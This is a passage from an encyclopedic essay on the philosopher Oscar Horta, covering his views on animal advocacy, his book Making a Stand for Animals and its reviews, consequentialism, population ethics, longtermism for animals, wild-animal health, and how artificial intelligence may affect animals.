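A stronger reason for Horta's preference is that more than diet is at stake. In *Animal Advocates Should Focus On Antispeciesism, Not Veganism*, Vinding (2020) points out that vegan advocacy leaves out wild animals, and that people easily confuse it with environmentalism, whose supporters often recommend killing animals for the sake of an ecosystem. People who become vegan for their health do not thereby help wild animals, such as a fox with rabies. Vinding is not an independent judge of this strategy, since he co-founded the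 Center for Reducing Suffering, which later received the grant from Animal Ethics.

Advocates who prioritise farms reply that people listen to their message. A HuffPost writer defended the columnists Nicholas Kristof and Mark Bittman, who described cruelty on farms without asking readers to stop eating meat, arguing that asking might have made most readers refuse. Horta could accept much of this, since one of his own reasons for talking about speciesism is that people don't feel an advocate is imposing a diet on them.

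The disagreement is then about which undemanding message to choose, and the farm advocates have a good point. Animal Ethics' *Different approaches to animal advocacy* (2026) explains that the more ideas people have to accept before reaching a conclusion, the fewer will reach it. For example, a reader can object to cages without having any view about species.

Animal Charity Evaluators worried in 2015 that people who become concerned about wild animals may not change their behaviour, because there is often nothing in particular for them to do. Most people can help farmed animals directly by changing what they eat. In 2017, the reviewers also thought that persuading individuals probably achieves less than influencing companies or the law, though public attitudes might have to shift first.

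Horta says that the idea of speciesism is common in Spanish-speaking advocacy, even more common in French-speaking advocacy, and almost absent from the English-speaking world, where advocates stress factory farming and diet. He thinks the English-speaking approach is worse overall, but he gave Q and Jojo no figures on how animals or public opinion had fared under each. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the difference in impact between spreading different animal advocacy ideas* calls the relative effectiveness of these messages "far from obvious".

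Faunalytics' *Planting Seeds* comes closer to testing the snowball effect. The researchers asked people whether their latest encounter with animal advocacy had changed their behaviour, and ran an experiment that compared several kinds of advocacy with a control group. The experiment could show what caused a change but measured only immediate effects, while the survey covered a longer period but relied on people's own explanations of why they had changed. A full test would require following the people who were persuaded, and the people they talked to, for years.

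Horta told Morgado and Ludolf that attitudes change through conversation and also when social and institutional norms change. He thinks a Chinese government statement recognising animal welfare as a concern would be a huge step, even with little enforcement.

He also thinks advocates everywhere choose their campaigns badly, because they start work on a harm they notice and could change without first asking where they could help the most animals. Q objected that not everyone is a utilitarian, and that sympathy draws people to animals such as elephants. Horta replied that he isn't a utilitarian either, but still wants to do as much good as he can, especially for the worst off. He thinks sympathy matters because it makes a campaign cheaper to run, but that a less popular campaign may still be better if it helps far more animals.

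Horta himself appeals to sympathy when he suggests introducing people to invertebrates with butterflies, bees or dragonflies instead of cockroaches. This relies on the same preference for attractive animals that he elsewhere calls speciesist, and it will work against him if people come to care only about the attractive ones.

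## Books, the long-term future and artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

Horta presented the arguments from his papers to general readers in *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales* (roughly, "A Step Forward in Defence of Animals"), published in Madrid in 2017. He translated the book into English himself, and Routledge published it as *Making a Stand for Animals* in 2022. A Galician edition, *Na defensa dos animais*, is dated 2019 in the University of Santiago de Compostela's list of his publications. Horta planned a Brazilian edition for 2026, but its publication is unconfirmed.

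### The book and its reviewers

The first chapter argues against speciesism with examples such as the film *E.T.* It argues that most people think it would be wrong to hurt E.T., who isn't human, yet pay for animals to be hurt every day. The second chapter argues that sentience is what matters, so kicking a child or a pigeon is wrong because it hurts them. Horta gives most insects the benefit of the doubt about whether they can feel. The third chapter describes what happens to animals in hunting, zoos, farming, fishing and the clothing trade.

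In chapter four he asks readers to connect all this with their own habits. Animal Ethics' *Making a stand for animals* reprints one of his thought experiments, about a world full of red buttons. Pressing one gives a person pleasure but makes at least one animal suffer terribly and die. Blue buttons give a very similar pleasure and harm no animals, but people who press the red ones say it isn't really the same.

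Horta also calculates how a plate of chicken affects the bird, and Villamor Iglesias (2019) sets out the calculation in full in *Defendiendo a los animales*. The meal takes about fifteen minutes. For each plate, a chicken spends about nine days on a farm and loses about two years of life. If the meal is 24 mouthfuls, each one accounts for nine hours on the farm. The two lost years are harder to count than the nine days, because if nobody ordered chicken, farmers wouldn't breed the bird at all.

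Horta addresses that difficulty in chapter five, which answers common questions about veganism. Some people think it is acceptable to kill an animal painlessly after a good life that it would not otherwise have had. He replies that nobody would accept raising human beings in comfort and then killing them for their organs. Chapter six covers wild animals, the conflict with environmentalism and ways to help animals effectively. The last chapter is a short appeal to the reader.

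Villamor Iglesias, who teaches philosophy in secondary schools, called the book a worthy successor to Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and wanted schools to make it compulsory reading. Soto (2023), in *Making a Stand for Animals*, thought its arguments rest mainly on a demand that moral principles apply universally and on an appeal to the reader's strongest intuitions, which Horta follows to conclusions the reader may not expect. Soto, who also approved of the book, works at Horta's university and appears to be the Luis García Soto who supervised Horta's thesis, so he is not an independent reviewer.

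The most critical review of *Making a Stand for Animals* came from Peter Sandøe, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen who works with animal welfare scientists. Sandøe (2023) liked the book's plain language and its thought experiments, more than forty by his count, and considered Horta's work on wild animals an important contribution. But he found the account of farming exaggerated and sometimes wrong. Horta describes veal crates without mentioning that the European Union banned them in 2007, and states that castration makes animals grow faster, a claim Sandøe calls a simple falsehood.

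Horta also writes that only a minority of dogs live happy lives, but cites no evidence. Sandøe, who studies companion dogs in richer countries, calls this a clear exaggeration. They may be talking about different dogs, since Horta's claim covers dogs in general, including abandoned ones, but Horta still should have supported it. Sandøe adds that many children also suffer badly, and that nobody concludes from this that people should stop having children.

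On the organ example, Sandøe objects that humans can make long-term plans and fear for the future in ways that typical farm animals can't, so treating them differently need not be speciesist. Horta could reply with the argument from species overlap, because a newborn baby can't make long-term plans either. Sandøe's complaint about what the book leaves out is stronger. Horta hardly discusses whether a vegan may kill rats that get into the house, or whether she may keep a cat, which needs animal products to stay healthy, though these are among the first questions a sympathetic reader would ask.

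### Defining consequentialism

Horta has also published on general questions in ethics. Consequentialists hold that whether an action is right depends on its outcomes, but philosophers disagree about what else the word implies. Horta, O'Brien and Teran (2022), in *The Definition of Consequentialism*, asked specialists which of six definitions they preferred. The definitions differed on three conditions:

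- Value-dependence: rightness depends completely on how good or bad the outcomes are.
- Maximisation: rightness depends on bringing about as much good, or as little bad, as possible.
- Agent-neutrality: the outcomes have to be judged without reference to any particular agent's point of view.

The differences affect arguments such as the common objection that consequentialism demands too much of people. This objection is a problem for someone who thinks we must always do the most good, but not for someone who thinks it is enough to do a fair amount.

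In February 2021 the researchers wrote to 116 philosophers, all of them authors of papers that the PhilPapers website lists under "Varieties of Consequentialism" and that had at least one citation. Thirty-five replied, and 34 of them answered the question about consequentialism. The most popular definition, with 16 votes, includes value-dependence but neither of the other conditions. The runner-up, which adds agent-neutrality, got half as many. Counting the written answers that took a clear position, the votes on each condition were:

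| Condition | Necessary | Not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Value-dependence | 30 | 2 |
| Maximisation | 4 | 28 |
| Agent-neutrality | 12 | 19 |

The researchers recommend the winning definition as a standard, though they don't think any definition is the true one. The vote against maximisation is decisive, and it surprised them because definitions that include it are very common in the literature. The vote on agent-neutrality is much less secure, because four people changing their minds would have reversed it and 81 of those invited never replied. The same survey found no agreement about "teleology", a word some philosophers use for the same family of theories. Six of the 33 people who answered that question thought philosophers shouldn't use the word in this context.

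### Population ethics and equality

In the same year Horta and Mat Rozas published a short paper on the mere addition paradox, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit devised. The paradox starts with a population, A, whose members all have excellent lives. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. If everyone then moves to the same level, slightly above the new average, things seem to get better. Repeating these steps seems to show that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

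Horta and Rozas argue that the paradox doesn't take us quite that far. They consider a series of populations, each twice as large as the one before and slightly worse off. Suppose well-being falls by one point at each step and a life at zero is neutral. To get from 50 to 49, we can double the population by adding people at 47. The average is then 48.5, so giving everyone 49 is an improvement. But to get from 2 to 1 in the same way, the people we add must start below zero, and adding miserable lives seems to make things worse. Someone who just adds up well-being avoids this difficulty and ranks the huge population at level 1 far above A.

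This limit depends on going one step at a time. If we add an enormous number of people at 0.5 to population A and then raise everyone to 1, we reach the same outcome without adding any life below zero. The result therefore corrects how philosophers usually present the paradox, but it does little to help anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant avoid it. Horta's interest in such models is partly practical. According to Oxford Talks' *Professor Oscar Horta*, he gave a lecture in May 2023 on the risk that highly idealised models in population ethics lead to bad outcomes for humans and other animals.

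Horta told Q and Jojo in 2025, "I am an egalitarian." He wants as little suffering as possible, but he also wants to prevent anyone from being in a very bad situation. He objects that utilitarians may have to accept such a situation if the total is better.

Suppose a vet has enough medicine either to treat one dog, reducing its suffering from 10 to 0, or to treat twelve others, reducing the suffering of each from 2 to 1. A utilitarian treats the twelve, because that removes 12 units of suffering instead of 10. One simple way to give more weight to the worst off is to square each dog's suffering before adding. Treating the single dog then counts for 100, and treating the twelve counts for 12 × (4 − 1) = 36. It would take at least 34 mildly ill dogs to outweigh the single dog. Horta gave no formula, and a different one would change that threshold.

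Strictly speaking, the example shows priority for the worst off, which differs from valuing equality. If one dog has a welfare of 10 and another has 5, bringing the first down to 5 makes them equal but helps neither. A strict egalitarian sees something good in that, while someone who only gives priority to the worst off does not. Horta explained his view to Q and Jojo in terms of protecting the worst off.

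### Animals in the long-term future

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future should be one of our priorities when we decide how to act. Most of its defenders write about the future of humanity, as Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, also complain. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, a paper that appeared in the journal *World Futures*, argue that this restriction is unjustified. The version of longtermism that they themselves accept goes like this:

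1. Unless the world ends soon, the great majority of sentient beings will live in the long-term future.
2. Their interests count as much as the equal interests of those alive today.
3. What people do now can affect how those lives go.
4. So making the long-term future better for sentient beings should be a priority.

Nothing here mentions humans. To leave animals out, someone would have to show either that animals' interests don't matter or that nothing people do will affect them. The first claim is extreme, since even a person who thinks an animal's pain matters much less than a human's has to count it. Horta and Rozas spend most of the paper on the second claim, describing ways the future could go badly for animals.

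People kill more than eighty billion land vertebrates a year, along with about two trillion aquatic vertebrates and perhaps tens of trillions of invertebrates. These numbers could grow if people eat more animal products or switch to smaller animals. Even if people killed only eight billion land vertebrates a year, about a tenth of the present number, they would kill eight trillion in a thousand years.

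The harm to each animal could also get worse. Biologists might redesign existing animals for food or research, or build new sentient organisms from lifeless components. Such an organism might be so unlike familiar animals that nobody would recognise its suffering. Even an attempt to breed animals that feel less pain could fail without anyone noticing. In a note, Horta and Rozas say the same concern should extend to digital minds if anyone ever creates them.

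Horta and Rozas expect climate change to affect wild animals too. As the climate warms, cold regions will be able to support more animals, and the first to colonise them will mostly be species that have very many offspring, nearly all of which die young. Horta and Rozas acknowledge that numbers in the oceans are likely to fall, because cold water supports more life, but think the increase on land may be larger. Nobody knows either total well. If the decrease in the oceans is larger, then on their own view of wild animals' lives, warming could reduce suffering overall.

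Their most speculative worry is about humans spreading life beyond Earth. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions, crashed on the Moon, where the tardigrades had no chance of multiplying. But scientists have discussed recreating Earth's ecosystems on Mars and sending microbes to other planets, where sentient animals might eventually evolve. Competition for limited resources would then presumably produce the same pattern of many births and early deaths.

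### Objections to the longtermist argument

Horta and Rozas answer at length the objection that technology or moral progress will solve these problems anyway. They argue that people can go on benefiting from technology that harms animals, and that those who wish animals no harm may still spread suffering through indifference, for instance by settling other planets. Moral progress for animals also seems to depend on people promoting concern for them, so it would be less likely if everyone relied on it and stopped promoting that concern.

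They say much less about whether anyone can foresee the effects of acting now. They reply that a longtermist only has to believe that we have some influence over the distant future. But some influence isn't enough if we can't tell whether it will be good or bad, and even good effects may fade. Suppose advocates win a ban on insect farming, and each year there is a 1% chance that a government reverses it. The ban will last a hundred years on average, which makes it very valuable, but its chance of surviving a thousand years is only about 1 in 23,000. Effects on the distant future outweigh nearer ones only if some changes are much harder to reverse than that.

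Others think that helping the animals suffering now is more urgent. Sandøe expects animal welfare scientists to give priority to the vast numbers that will be around for the foreseeable future. Horta told Morgado and Ludolf that ignoring those who will live later is a form of discrimination, and that a short-term outlook has hurt advocates' work before. They did nothing to stop factory farming and industrial fish farming before these became established, and he thinks they are repeating the mistake with insects. This is his best argument, because it doesn't require any prediction about the distant future. Insect farming is already growing, and it is presumably easier to stop a farm from being built than to close it. However, the argument supports planning a few decades ahead more clearly than planning for the next million years.

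Philosophers who want longtermism to include animals mainly disagree about how much further to extend it. O'Brien (2024) argues in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, which he wrote with feedback from Horta, that animals should be a central concern because of their numbers, their capacity to suffer and our ability to influence their futures. *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value* replies to O'Brien by extending longtermism to ecosystems and all forms of life. Horta accepts that someone who wants to preserve biodiversity for millennia is a longtermist, but he disagrees about what is worth preserving because he thinks that only individuals, not ecosystems, can suffer.

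### One Health and wild animals

Horta's 2026 paper on One Health, the approach that links the health of people, animals and ecosystems, discusses ways to help wild animals now. Authorities have dropped vaccine baits from aircraft to protect wild animals from rabies, and vets have treated mountain gorillas for respiratory infections, but the aim of such work has almost always been to protect people, livestock or endangered species. The paper argues that the animals' own well-being should also count, and that this would change which programmes get funding. Sarcoptic mange, a skin disease caused by mites, gets little attention unless it threatens a population that conservationists want to save. Concern for badgers would also have given British authorities a reason to vaccinate those that might carry tuberculosis rather than kill them.

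A striking example is the screwworm, an insect whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals and kill between 20% and 80% of those they infest. Governments eliminated it from North America as far south as the Panamanian jungle by releasing large numbers of sterile insects. Their aim was to protect livestock, but they also spared many wild animals. The paper supports extending the programme to South America.

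Few other deaths are likely to be as painful, so the case for intervening is stronger here than for most vaccines. The paper recommends starting new programmes before researchers have worked out all the indirect effects, because people have run and monitored similar programmes for decades, and new ones would attract money and scientists to the field.

### Artificial intelligence

Horta now regards artificial intelligence as the most important emerging issue for animals, partly because he expects it to speed up every other technology. He says AI is already making it possible to build much larger factory farms, and he and Rozas cite work by Peter Singer and Tse Yip Fai on how farmers use AI to make animal production more profitable.

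Horta also predicted, in an interview with Morgado and Ludolf, that automation could make fish farms profitable where labour now costs too much, and that AI will multiply the number of animals people use, including shrimps. The Portuguese version of the interview gives the current shrimp total as 25 billion a year instead of 25 trillion, apparently because someone mistranslated the Spanish *billón*, which means "trillion".

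He also thinks AI could benefit animals by helping scientists to develop cultivated meat, replace animal experiments and find new ways to reduce suffering in the wild, and by making advocates more efficient. He expects cultivated products to reduce the use of animals greatly but probably not to end it. Much will depend on whether the cost of farming animals or the cost of substitutes falls faster. Automation that makes shrimp cheaper to farm is bad for shrimps, but there may eventually be fewer farms if AI makes a good substitute cheaper still.

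Horta also thinks that most language models currently learn speciesist values, and he is concerned that they may pass these on to the hundreds of millions of people who ask them for advice. He thinks it very likely that future systems will inherit the values of present ones. In 2025 he told Q and Jojo that AI systems might eventually "lock in" attitudes towards animals, and that there may still be time to prevent this.

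Horta offered no measurements for this. Researchers could test the first part by giving a model pairs of questions that differ only in the animal, such as a dog or a pig, and checking whether it rates the same injury as less serious in the pig. Even clear evidence of bias wouldn't show that later systems will inherit it, because developers can change the training. But the possibility of lock-in matters a great deal to his longtermism. If AI reduced the yearly chance of reversing a policy from 1% to 0.01%, the policy would last ten thousand years on average instead of a hundred, whether it was good or bad.

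Horta directed a documentary on the subject, *AI & Animals*, with Alba García Bernal. FilmAffinity's *AI & Animals* (2026) gives its length as 36 minutes. The film discusses automated farms, wild animals and how advocates can use AI. According to Species Unite's *New documentary explores the impact of AI on factory-farmed animals*, one concern raised in the film is that farmed animals will have much less contact with people and that their social and emotional needs will go unmet. The film's announcement, *Launching AI and Animals*, repeats Horta's point that advocates acted too late against factory farming.

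The people interviewed in UnchainedTV's *AI & Animals* include Peter Singer and the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo. Most of the sixteen listed participants are from universities and animal organisations, and none are from a farming company. A farmer might have said whether cameras and sensors help staff notice sick animals sooner, which is one way automation could make life on a farm less bad.
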